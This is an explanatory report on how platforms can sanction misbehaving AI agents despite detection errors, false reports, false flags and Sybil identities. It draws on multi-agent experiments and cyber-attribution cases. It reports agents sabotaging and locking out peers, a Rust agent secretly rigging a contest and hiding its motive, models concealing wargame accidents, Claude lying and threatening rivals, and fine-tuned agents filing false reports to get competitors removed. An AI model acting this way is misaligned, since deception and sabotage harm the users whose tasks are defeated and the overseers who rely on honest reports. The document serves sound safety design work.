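
Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome: one agent forcibly shut the others out, all but one agent gave up, all three accepted a truce, or the run never settled.

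With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled, and dozens were unresolved when time ran out. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. But the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict constructively, and in some of their truces an agent had won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action faster.

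Many of the truces came after agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. The agents apologised in shared files or in notes attached to their code changes, removed their malicious software, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted that it had behaved badly by running a hidden program and wrote that "my peers have behaved with integrity". Anthropic did not test these steps separately, so it is unclear which of them brought about a truce.

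In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to hide that motive. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions. The contest ended the sabotage, but the agent that best disguised its proposal got its way, and two users didn't get what they had asked for.

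All three agents in each run were copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to understand each other and agree. None had instructions to exploit a truce. Agents from different companies might find it harder to stop punishing each other, and training them to resist exploitation can have side effects. Anderson notes that in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, Claude lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this partly to training Claude to withstand hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training and some business-specific training out of Opus 4.8.

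### Conflicts whose origin nobody knows

Agents may be unable to tell what caused a conflict if it began long ago or if they keep no memory between sessions. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models this situation with two groups that take turns to act. A different member acts each time and sees only whether the other group's last action looked friendly or hostile. Each group has a small probability μ₀ of being permanently hostile. A normal group prefers to cooperate if the other will too, but members misread a friendly act as hostile with probability π.

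A single misreading starts a run of hostile acts, because each member responds to the hostility it sees. If there have been t chances for a misreading, a member that sees hostility should believe that the other group is permanently hostile with probability

μₜ = μ₀ / [μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − (1 − π)ᵗ)]

As time (t) passes, it becomes more likely that a mistake started the conflict at some point, so the probability that the other group is inherently hostile falls. Once that probability is low enough, a member tries a friendly act despite the hostility. If the other group is normal, it responds in kind, and cooperation resumes until the next misreading.

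For example, suppose that μ₀ is 10%, π is 5%, and each member gets 10 if both sides cooperate, 7 if both are hostile and 0 if it cooperates alone. A friendly act is then worth trying when the probability that the other group is permanently hostile is below about 26%. That probability is 69% after one chance for a mistake and 25% after eight, so the groups try to restart cooperation every eight periods. If both groups are normal, they spend about 20% of the time in conflict.

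Making mistakes rarer reduces conflict only slightly. If π is 1%, hostility is stronger evidence of bad intent, so the groups wait 32 periods before trying to cooperate again and still spend 15% of the time in conflict. As the error rate approaches zero, this share falls only to about 14%. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that wasteful conflict disappears only if mistakes and permanently hostile groups both become very rare. A platform that improves its detector should therefore also give agents grounds to trust each other, such as reliable records of past cooperation.

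Knowing who started the conflict would help too. If a group learned that the other side had turned hostile after misreading the group's friendly act, it would realise that the hostility revealed nothing about the other side's nature and would cooperate again. AI agents could get this information from a log that shows the order of events. When groups can see several recent actions but not the whole history, conflicts still begin and end repeatedly.

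Agents that start each session without memory resemble the model's short-lived members. But the model leaves out agents that gain by cheating a cooperative partner. If agents could gain this way, as in a prisoner's dilemma, the model's only stable outcome would be permanent defection. Trying cooperation after a fixed time is therefore a good way to end a misunderstanding, but a poor response to deliberate cheating.

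### Language models in simulated crises

Wargames offer some evidence of how language models react when an opponent's hostile act may have been a mistake. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Once a side was making nuclear threats or going further, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would make its action one to three steps more severe than it had chosen. Only that side knew it was an accident.

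Accidents occurred on 46 turns across 18 games. The models were prompted to consider telling their opponent, but none did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate and attributed them to the other leader's character. Some models used the confusion to their advantage. After its own accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable, which gave it a "madman" window. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a side that learns it started a conflict by mistake wants to end it, but the AI models knew about their accidents and mostly carried on.

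The game probably encouraged this, because it had a winner and disclosure could have looked weak. By contrast, the agents in Anthropic's experiment had separate tasks and no reason to want the others to fail. Payne's prompts also kept showing an opponent's most serious broken promises long after other moves had dropped out, so one accident could damage trust for many turns. Because the game had only two sides, the models had to work out only whether an act was intentional, not who had done it.

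None of the models made a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any of them chose was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Threats were also a poor way to end a conflict, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar results from an earlier wargame, in which models escalated even from a neutral start and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

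Instructions can change how much agents escalate. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), all eight models escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, and reminders of norms strongly reduced escalation. An operator could add such reminders to its agents' instructions, but an opponent could send the agents messages that encourage escalation.

### Smaller and slower replies

Forgiveness shortens a chain of punishments by leaving some apparent offences unanswered, while proportion makes each response smaller. Suppose that every response in the earlier illustration does s times as much harm as the sanction it answers. The total harm is then 1/(1 − wks) times that of the first sanction. With w at 30% and k at 3, halving the size of each response reduces the total from 10 times the harm of the first sanction to 1.8 times. If each response is instead 20% harsher than the last, the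 total grows without limit.

Strict proportion makes cheating profitable when the enforcer misses some offences. In the five-agent example, the detector catches and correctly names A 48% of the time. If A takes 10 extra credits and only has to return them when named, it keeps an average of 5.2. To remove the profit, the platform would have to take about 21 credits each time it names A, slightly more than twice the gain. But if every agent that saw an unjustified sanction also responded twice as harshly, even a w of 20% would lead to unlimited harm. The platform should therefore impose the larger penalty itself and allow other agents only a limited response, such as refusing one deal. An offender could still split a large theft into many small ones, so the platform should add up offences over time.

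Language models may not be consistent enough to choose a proportionate response. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models the same nuclear policy questions five times, reordering the answer choices each time. On questions about escalation, all five answers matched only 43% of the time. Penalties set by a fixed schedule would be more predictable than penalties a model chooses case by case.

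Delaying a punishment gives the punishing agent time to receive more evidence and notice its mistake, but it also weakens deterrence, especially against short-lived agents. If an offender has a 10% chance of disappearing each round, a penalty delayed by ten rounds will reach it only 35% of the time. The penalty would need to be nearly three times as large to deter as well as an immediate one. An offender can also use the delay to do more damage or move its gains elsewhere. A platform could prevent this by freezing the disputed credits immediately and deciding later who should have them.

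### Explanations and apologies

An agent that explains a harmful act can stop its partner from mistaking an accident for an attack. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had agents running Gemma 3 play a prisoner's dilemma for 30 rounds, with a 10% chance that each move would be reversed. In one game without messages, the agents' moves stopped matching, they retaliated against each other's earlier moves, and both ended up defecting every round. When ordinary agents could send messages, their probability of returning to cooperation after both had defected rose from 9% to 22%.

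Deceptive agents used the same messages to hide their intentions. They broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, while ordinary and benevolent agents broke about 1% or less. A classifier trained on the words of their private reasoning could not tell which promises they meant to break, so an enforcer can't rely on that reasoning to reveal a lie. Broken promises are better evidence. Allowing for the 10% of moves that were reversed by accident, one broken promise raises the odds that an agent is deceptive rather than ordinary about sevenfold, and two raise them about 50-fold.

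In the two-player game, deceptive agents earned less than ordinary ones because partners stopped cooperating with them. In a four-player game with a shared resource, the other players could not exclude a deceptive agent from the benefits. A lone deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them, because its promises to help encouraged the others to keep doing the work. Explanations are therefore safest where agents can withhold help from an agent that lied.

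An apology also admits fault. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents running the same model how their last round had gone, let them apologise, and then asked each to cooperate or defect. The table gives the results for cases where the only agent to defect in the last round chose to apologise.

| Model | Apologising agent then cooperated | Its partner then cooperated |
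|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always kept to their apologies, but their partners often didn't believe them or took advantage of them. Mistral also apologised almost every time its partner had cheated it, and then cooperated only about 20% of the time. An enforcer that treated those apologies as admissions of guilt would have blamed the agent that had been cheated.

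When agents could also offer to take on some of their partner's penalty, mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 or Gemini apologised with such an offer after a one-sided defection, but not when Claude or Mistral did. The agents chose whether to apologise or make the offer, so these results don't prove that the offer caused the cooperation. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a single, more controlled test. The researchers made one of two competing sellers overproduce. The other retaliated, but returned to its cooperative level as soon as the first cut its output below its own fair share.

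An agent that knows it made a mistake can also accept one round of retaliation without retaliating in turn, after which cooperation resumes immediately. This fails if the victim misread a harmless act, because the accused agent doesn't know that it has anything to make up for.

An agent that can apologise without fully repairing the harm has a reason to offend again. If it gains 10 credits by cheating and gives back 5 with its apology, it still profits, so the platform should require full repair and give less weight to each further apology. The platform should also avoid punishing honest admissions so severely that agents do better by staying silent, as Payne's models seem to have done.

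### Reversible sanctions and human decisions

Reversible sanctions limit the harm from mistakes that the other safeguards don't prevent. A platform can suspend an agent instead of deleting it, or hold its credits instead of giving them to the victim. If the platform later clears the agent, it also has to undo the sanctions that followed from the first, using the records that link each sanction to its cause. Otherwise, the agent's defenders may stay suspended, or an agent that punished them may not regain its good standing.

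Some losses remain after a suspension is reversed, such as a sale the agent missed. An enforcer that treats suspensions as harmless may also impose them on weak evidence. A rival could then keep an innocent agent suspended almost permanently by making one accusation after another, without proving any of them. The platform could limit how long an agent can stay suspended before someone reviews the evidence.

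A human can settle conflicts that agents can't, particularly when the agents' instructions are incompatible. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that two states' offensive and defensive cyber agents could each learn to act more aggressively and spiral into repeated attacks unless people manage the escalation. It describes "circuit breakers" that call for human intervention once an agent's activity crosses a threshold. A platform could base its threshold on the share of sanctions that respond to earlier sanctions. If that share reached 80%, for example, the average chain would be five sanctions long, and the platform could block new sanctions until someone had investigated.

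The pause can favour an offender. If an agent seizes a shared resource and then calls for a human, a freeze leaves that agent in control of it. Restoring the resource to its state before the dispute would remove that advantage, if the platform has kept a copy. Agents can also send a human so many disputes that important ones are delayed, or present a biased choice as neutral, as the Rust agent did with its contest. The reviewer should therefore see the original instructions and every side's logs, not only the account of the agent that asked for help.

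## Protecting enforcement from false reports and disguised offences

An agent that gives a human reviewer a slanted account of a dispute is trying to cause an error. Most of the errors discussed so far have been accidents, such as a weak detector naming the wrong agent. Accidents harm agents by chance, but an attacker can target the rival whose punishment would benefit it most. It can accuse that rival of something that never happened, or commit an offence and make it look like the rival's work.

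### How agents came to file false reports

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes three simulated settings in which competing agents could report each other over 15 rounds. In the first, 16 to 64 marketing agents wrote social media posts for different products, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourites. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request, and five simulated users chose the better answer. In the third, 4 to 20 fishing companies shared a lake of 3,000 fish that partly regrew after each catch. The researchers adapted the rules for each setting from real ones, such as Meta's advertising standards. An agent could report as many others as it liked, and an agent the system removed earned nothing more.

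The researchers made half of the agents misaligned by fine-tuning a model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with marketing, fishing or reporting. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model behave badly in general. The good agents had the same amount of training on sound advice and secure code, so extra training alone couldn't explain a difference between the two groups. In three other versions, the researchers used prompts instead of training to make agents misaligned. The mildest prompt was to win at all costs, and the most explicit was to get rivals removed with made-up reports.

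At first, any report removed its target immediately. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules far more often than the good ones. The bad agents also filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot settings, where the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Some wrote down their motives, including one marketing agent that decided to report a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

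In the fishery, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that a company that overfishes leaves less for everyone, so even a selfish agent has good reason to report the real offenders. A marketing agent, by contrast, benefits from the removal of any competitor, honest or not, because either kind can attract votes. Even in the fishery, though, bad agents with the win-at-all-costs prompt filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

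A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, produced the same pattern after the same fine-tuning. The researchers didn't test their explanation directly, for instance by making it profitable to remove honest fishers, and false reporting didn't increase with the number of competitors. If the explanation is right, though, a platform could discourage false reports by reducing what the reporter gains. For example, a marketplace could avoid passing a removed seller's customers to the seller that reported it.

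### Five ways to act on a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared this first system, "remove on report", with four others.

Under "check first", a small language model reads the accused agent's last three rounds of visible actions, the rules and the reporter's reason. The system removes the accused only if the model finds a clear violation. A reporter whose report is rejected loses nothing and can try again in the next round. "Punish rejected reporters" fixes this by removing the reporter when the model rejects its report.

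"Weight by reliability" keeps a score for each reporter:

ρ = (2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

Here v is the number of a reporter's reports that the model has upheld, and f is the number it has rejected. Each report adds the reporter's score to a suspicion total for the accused. The model checks the accused only when that total reaches 2/3. The system then updates the scores of everyone who contributed and resets the total. A new reporter starts with a score of 2/3, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. "Escalating penalty" works the same way but makes each further false report count more than the one before.

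The researchers tested all five systems in 12 settings, pairing each of the three environments with each of the four kinds of bad agent. For each system, they plotted the share of rule-breakers removed against the share of compliant agents removed as the rounds passed. They then divided the area under this curve by the area that random removals would give, so a result of 1 is no better than chance.

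| System | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishery, fine-tuned | Lowest of 12 settings | Settings where it came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Punish rejected reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 5 |
| Weight by reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Escalating penalty | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4 |

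Punishing rejected reporters came first most often, but only against agents whose prompts hinted at or demanded false reporting. Such agents file so many false reports that the system removes them. Against the fine-tuned chatbots, this system did worse than chance. The escalating penalty came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never fell below 1.77, which makes it the safer choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of attacker to expect. In eight settings, it also needed less computing for checks than the system that checked every report.

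Punishing rejected reporters does badly when honest agents make mistakes, because it treats one mistake the same as repeated false reports. Suppose an honest agent files one report per round and the model rejects 5% of them, because either the agent or the model was wrong. Its chance of surviving 15 rounds is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. An agent that breaks the rules but never reports anyone runs no such risk. In the marketing setting with the win-at-all-costs prompt, punishing rejected reporters removed about the same share of rule-breakers by the end as the escalating penalty did, but roughly twice the share of compliant agents.

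Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The researchers ran each setting eight times for these figures and four times for a separate test of the escalating penalty. The result for fine-tuned marketing agents with the same configuration was 2.76 in the eight-run set and 3.40 in the four-run set. The escalating penalty's consistency across settings is therefore better evidence for it than its lead in any one setting.

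### Working out a reporter's reliability

Suppose that a reporter has filed two valid reports and two false ones. Under the plain rule, its reliability has fallen from 0.67 to

(2 + 2)/(3 + 2 + 2) = 4/7 = 0.57

Under the escalating rule, the first false report counts k times, the second 2k times, and so on. With the researchers' usual penalty factor of k = 3, the two false reports count as 3 + 6 = 9, which gives

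(2 + 2)/(3 + 2 + 9) = 4/14 = 0.29

It takes two reports with a weight of 0.57 each to trigger a check, or three with a weight of 0.29 each. The platform never removes the reporter for filing false reports. It only reduces the reporter's influence over whom it investigates.

Escalation is meant to stop agents from laundering their reputation by filing easy, accurate reports to make up for false ones. The table shows how many valid reports a reporter needs to get back to its starting score.

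| False reports filed | Plain rule | Each false report counts three times | Escalating rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

An attacker that files 300 reports and wants to keep its score at 2/3 or above can therefore include up to 100 false ones under the plain rule, 42 if each false report counts three times, and only nine under the escalating rule. Those nine could still do a lot of damage if the attacker saves them for its most important rivals.

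Honest reporters also lose influence under the escalating rule if they stay long enough. Ye and Steinhardt prove that reliability tends to zero for any reporter with a constant share of false reports, however small. An honest agent with 5% of its reports rejected would have a reliability of about 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. Their simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too short for this to matter much. A platform that runs for years would need to let old false reports expire, although a patient attacker could then wait for its own to expire and start again.

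### How much depends on the judge

Every system except "remove on report" relies on a language model to decide whether a report is valid. The reliability score counts the reports that the model upheld, whether or not they were true. An attacker that finds a type of false accusation the model tends to believe would therefore gain reliability with each lie. The simulations used a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, because a larger one would cost too much to run on every report. None of the attacks targeted the model directly, for example by hiding instructions to it in the reason for a report.

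The researchers also used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to determine which agents had broken the rules. Its verdicts matched those of a stronger model that read the full transcripts for 81% to 89% of agents, depending on the setting, but it missed between a fifth and a quarter of the rule-breakers that the stronger model found. So some of the "compliant" agents that the systems removed had probably broken a rule. A platform could have people recheck a random sample of upheld and rejected reports, including those from its most trusted reporters, to find its judge's errors.

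The simulations also made half of the agents bad. With that share, a system that removes 60% of bad agents and 20% of good ones would remove mostly bad agents. But if only one agent in twenty were bad, 86% of the agents it removed would be good.

### Noticing a source that lies

Agents also hear about each other outside any formal reporting system, so they have to work out whom to believe. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only what four scripted scouts told it. Each scout described part of the situation, and their accounts overlapped. One lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision, so its reports eventually contradicted the honest ones. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

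Newer models did better. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62. Anthropic compared the models with two policies, a simple one that averaged all the reports and one that ignored the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. An operator could build the second policy's check for contradictions into the software around its agent, because a listener that always runs this check doesn't need to suspect anyone in advance.

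Telling agents to be more suspicious could do harm. In Anthropic's tests where facts were spread across a group of agents, the group often went wrong because it ignored the one agent that knew something decisive. An honest agent that is the only witness to an offence is in a similar position, because its report contradicts everyone else's. An enforcer should therefore look for evidence that would settle a disagreement before it discounts the minority source.

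Public gossip gives agents more reports to compare. Zhu and colleagues added two attackers to their donation game. The attackers praised each other, spread false criticism of the honest agents and never helped anyone. With most models, the honest agents checked the messages against each other, discounted the false criticism and stopped helping agents that repeatedly defected, so they still earned more than the attackers.

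In both experiments, the liars were few and each had one identity. If an attacker controlled three of the four scouts, those three could tell the same lie, and the listener would conclude that the honest scout was lying.

### Discarded and multiplied identities

A reliability score is useful only if agents keep their names. Under the escalating rule, one false report lowers a new reporter's score from 0.67 to 0.33, and the reporter then needs six valid reports to recover. A reporter that could register under a new name would return to 0.67 immediately, though Ye and Steinhardt's agents couldn't do this.

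Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyse how free name changes harm a community. In their model, randomly paired players play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. Everyone can see the record attached to each name. In each round, a share α of players leaves for good and newcomers replace them. Players occasionally make mistakes.

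If names are permanent, nearly everyone cooperates and the average payoff is close to 1. If names are free, a player can defect, change its name and return as a newcomer. To prevent this, established players have to treat newcomers badly enough that starting again isn't worth it. In the best arrangement, a newcomer cooperates with an established player, which often defects in return. The newcomer is in effect paying dues. With many players and very rare mistakes, the average payoff is

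1 − α/(2 − α)

This is about 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave each round, and 0.89 if a fifth leave. Dues take up a larger share of a shorter stay, which is a problem for platforms with short-lived agents.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better. Established players must be better off than newcomers, or they would defect and return as newcomers. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to transfer something from newcomers to established players. When an established player defects against a cooperative newcomer, the pair gets 2 − 1 = 1 in total, compared with 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. Newcomers could instead be trusted unless an established player defected in the previous round, but in a large population somebody makes a mistake almost every round, so newcomers would nearly always face distrust anyway.

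A platform could start new reporters at a reliability of 1/3 instead of 2/3, so that it would check a newcomer's first report only if another agent's report supported it. This would remove the advantage of changing names after one false report, but an honest newcomer that had been cheated would also have to wait for a second accuser.

An entry fee avoids mistreating newcomers, but it excludes those that can't afford it. In Friedman and Resnick's example, money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones, so a fee large enough to deter the rich keeps the poor out. They prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once per community. A trusted body checks the person's identity and certifies the identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic method that works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. For AI agents, the body would have to issue these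 identifiers to operators rather than to individual agents, because an operator can create new agents at will.

An attacker can also use many names at once, which is known as a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that uses three identities to report good experiences with a fourth. The same three identities could file matching complaints about a rival. In the reliability system, each new identity would start with a score of 2/3.

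This already seems common in one real system. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied ERC-8004, a public registry on several blockchains where agents can list themselves and clients can rate them. Its rules forbid an agent's owner from rating the agent, but the owner can do so from another account. The researchers found that making or destroying a reputation cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains they studied.

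Researchers flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated fake identities. Without those reviewers' ratings, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum and 87% on Base would have no valid rating left. Few ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. The percentages depend on how the researchers identified coordination, and most of the registered agents weren't active services, so a busier marketplace might produce different results.

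Ratings based on payments are harder to fake. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) used 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million in total, to rate service providers. A provider's rating for a particular buyer depends on how payments connect it to providers that the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on the ratings for 813 buyers, manipulation cost 20% of what those buyers had spent in total. This was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard system that recommends what similar buyers chose.

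A platform could apply the same idea to accusations by accepting them only from agents that have paid the accused or sold to it. An attacker could still buy something cheap from a rival to file a complaint against that rival. The platform might therefore also limit the weight of a report to the value of the deal.

### Making an offence look like somebody else's

A false flag doesn't require a false report, because the victim's own evidence points to the wrong agent. Baliga and colleagues extend their model to study whom an attacker will imitate. In the extended model, one attacker can leave traces that point to any of the others, and the enforcer allows for this. All else equal, the attacker more often imitates agents that attack frequently and agents whose attacks are easy to detect, identify or copy.

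For example, suppose that C attacks in 5% of rounds and can imitate either A or B. A attacks in 20% of rounds and B in 5%. Their own attacks leave traces pointing to them 60% of the time, and C's imitation succeeds 60% of the time. Ignore all other errors. If C always imitates A, then after a trace pointing to A, C is guilty with probability

(0.05 × 0.6)/(0.05 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.6) = 20%

If C always imitates B, the corresponding probability is 50%, because B seldom attacks. Imitating A is safer for C, and becomes even safer if the enforcer gets better at recognising A. If A's attacks point to A 90% of the time and C's imitation works as well as before, the probability that C is guilty falls to 14%.

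C can't imitate A too often, because each imitation makes traces pointing to A weaker evidence against A and stronger evidence against C. The model therefore lets the imitator split its attacks among several disguises. It allows only one attacker to imitate others, since several imitators might all copy the same agent just because the others did.

Known offenders can benefit from being imitated. Baliga and colleagues cite GhostNet, a spying operation that investigators traced to China in 2009. The investigators considered whether another country had run it from inside China to mislead them. China's reputation makes it a good country to impersonate, so it can plausibly deny such operations even when it is guilty.

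AI agents can easily imitate each other, as they did when they disguised their software during the conflict over one codebase. An agent can run the same model as a rival, use a similar name and copy its way of working. Group punishment makes this more rewarding, because if a platform suspends all of an operator's agents after one offence, an attacker can remove the whole group by framing one of them.

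### The 2018 Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, software later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers supporting the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, around the opening ceremony. It shut down Wi-Fi and display screens and prevented visitors from printing their tickets. Within days, different research teams had blamed Russia, China and North Korea.

Kaspersky Lab's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) describes how the security company nearly blamed the wrong group for a cyberattack. The attackers' files contained traces of the programming tools used to make them, and these traces perfectly matched those of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. They matched no other file that the company knew of. Some of the attackers' methods also resembled those of Lazarus. But when Kaspersky's researchers visited an affected site in South Korea, they found that the motive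 and other methods didn't fit Lazarus. They then checked each trace by hand and found that somebody had forged the traces, which didn't match the code itself.

The researchers believed that nobody had used this type of trace for attribution before, but the attackers had apparently predicted that an investigator would find it. An enforcer therefore can't assume that a clue is safe from forgery just because it is obscure.

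Kaspersky left open the question of who was responsible. In October 2020, 32 months after the attack, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced charges against members of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Prosecutors accuse two of them of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer, but no court had ruled on the charges. In *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), UK officials put the probability that this unit was responsible at 95% or more and said the unit had posed as both North Korean and Chinese hackers.

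An attacker can also disguise the kind of offence. According to *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers*, the same unit made its NotPetya software look like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The software was built to destroy, and victims could not recover their data. An enforcer looking for a culprit with a financial motive would have started with the wrong suspects.

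The strength of the Lazarus match depended on the chance that someone had forged it, but it seemed conclusive because an accidental match was so unlikely. Suppose an enforcer thinks an agent is 20% likely to be guilty and then finds a trace that appears in 90% of that agent's attacks. If the trace appears in only one in a thousand attacks by others, the probability of guilt rises to 99.6%. If one in ten other attackers would forge it, the probability rises to only 69%. More precise matching won't raise it back to 99.6%, because a good forgery also matches precisely.

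Several pieces of evidence are stronger than one only if an attacker would have to forge each separately. An attacker imitating another agent can copy its name, writing style and stated model together, so a match on all three may be little better than a match on one. A log kept by the service that received the request is harder to forge, but it can still point to the wrong agent if the attacker used a stolen login. Before relying on any type of evidence, an enforcer can ask its staff to try forging it, and give a match little weight if they succeed easily.

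## Testing how AI agents punish before relying on it

Trying to forge one type of evidence tests only that evidence. A platform also needs to know how agents with the power to punish will behave when some findings are wrong, and it can learn this in a simulation, where it knows who committed every offence.

### Setting up the test

The five-agent credit pool would be enough for a first test. The simulation keeps one record of what each agent really did, which only the testers can see, and another of the detector's findings, which the agents and the enforcer see. The testers can choose how often the detector's findings are wrong.

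The testers begin with correct findings and introduce one error at a time. The detector could report an offence in 5% of the rounds that had none, miss 20% of real offences, or name the wrong agent for 40% of real offences. A fifth version combines all three errors. The testers run every version with individual punishment, group punishment and no punishment, because the harm an error does can depend on how agents are punished. For example, false alarms matter more under group punishment than under individual punishment, and naming the wrong agent matters less. Agents should still see the findings when there is no punishment, so that the comparison isolates the effect of punishing.

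The testers should also run each combination with identical models and with a mix of models, each time with and without a dishonest agent that files false reports or imitates a rival. This makes 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 combinations. If the total payoff typically varies between runs by a third of its average, the testers need about 175 runs of each combination, or more than 10,000 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference. A platform could run all 60 a few times and then repeat the ones that matter most to it. Törnberg (2026) proposes experiments of this general kind in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, with matched populations of agents operating under different institutions.

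Some test runs need an offender that follows a script. If every agent is free to choose, a better detector may reduce offences so much that testers have too few to measure how often it names the right agent. A scripted offender keeps the number of offences constant, but it can't show whether punishment deters agents, so testers also need runs in which every agent is free to choose.

Testers should also vary where an offence happens, because a test that puts every offence in the same place could make a detector look almost perfect or almost useless. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), agents in a chain had to name the source of a fault. When all the agents belonged to one company, the accuracy of those one step from the fault ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on where in the chain the researchers had inserted it. Differences in distance from the fault can also make agents seem to protect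 their own companies. In one set-up with three companies, agents running a GPT model were right 13.4% of the time when the fault arose in their own company and 44.3% when it arose in another, but the gap disappeared once the researchers compared faults at the same distance from the agent.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes how to build a separate test of how an innocent agent responds to an accusation. The agent's work is correct, but the evidence for this is in a remote system it can't reach. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. The testers record whether the agent accepts the blame and whether it changes the work. They then replay a fixed series of events that succeeds if the work is intact and fails if the agent has damaged it. An enforcer that treats confessions as proof should run this test before anything else.

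### What to measure

Six measures cover most of what can go wrong: the number of offences, the number of innocent agents punished, the level of cooperation, the length of retaliation chains, agreement among observers and the total payoff. Testers should count offences from the true record. If they used the detector's findings instead, a detector that missed every offence would look like a perfect deterrent.

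| What goes wrong | How it shows in the measures |
|---|---|
| False alarms | Innocent agents pay penalties in rounds without an offence, and retaliation chains start from those penalties |
| Missed detections | Offences rise but sanctions don't |
| Misidentification | Innocent agents pay after real offences, and the guilty agent carries on |
| Observers hold different opinions | Agreement falls, and agents lose standing for refusing to help |
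| Observers make the same mistakes | Agreement stays high while more innocent agents pay |
| Penalties are too heavy | Cooperation holds or rises, but the total payoff falls |
| A dishonest agent exploits the system | Wrongful penalties fall mainly on its rivals |

Agreement between observers needs to be corrected for chance. If two observers each rate 90% of agents as good, they will agree 82% of the time even if they assign ratings independently.

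The total payoff should include both what punishers give up to punish and what the punished lose. The total can hide which agents bear these losses, so testers should report the payoffs of innocent agents separately.

### What language-model agents have done with the power to punish

Punishment can strongly increase cooperation among people, but it failed to do so among the language models tested in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026). The test copied a public goods experiment with people. Groups of four agents played ten rounds, and each agent received 20 tokens per round. Each token an agent put into the shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. In one version, an agent could then spend a token to take three from another member. The agents used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of models with downloadable weights.

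The option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but lowered the agents' by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Three of the six models punished high contributors more than low ones, and only the largest clearly targeted low contributors. Agents that had just been punished were no more likely to punish in the next round, so the punishment was not revenge. Calling the sanction a "fee" or a "deduction" had no consistent effect. The program that read the agents' answers counted any it couldn't parse as no punishment, so the agents may have punished more than the results show.

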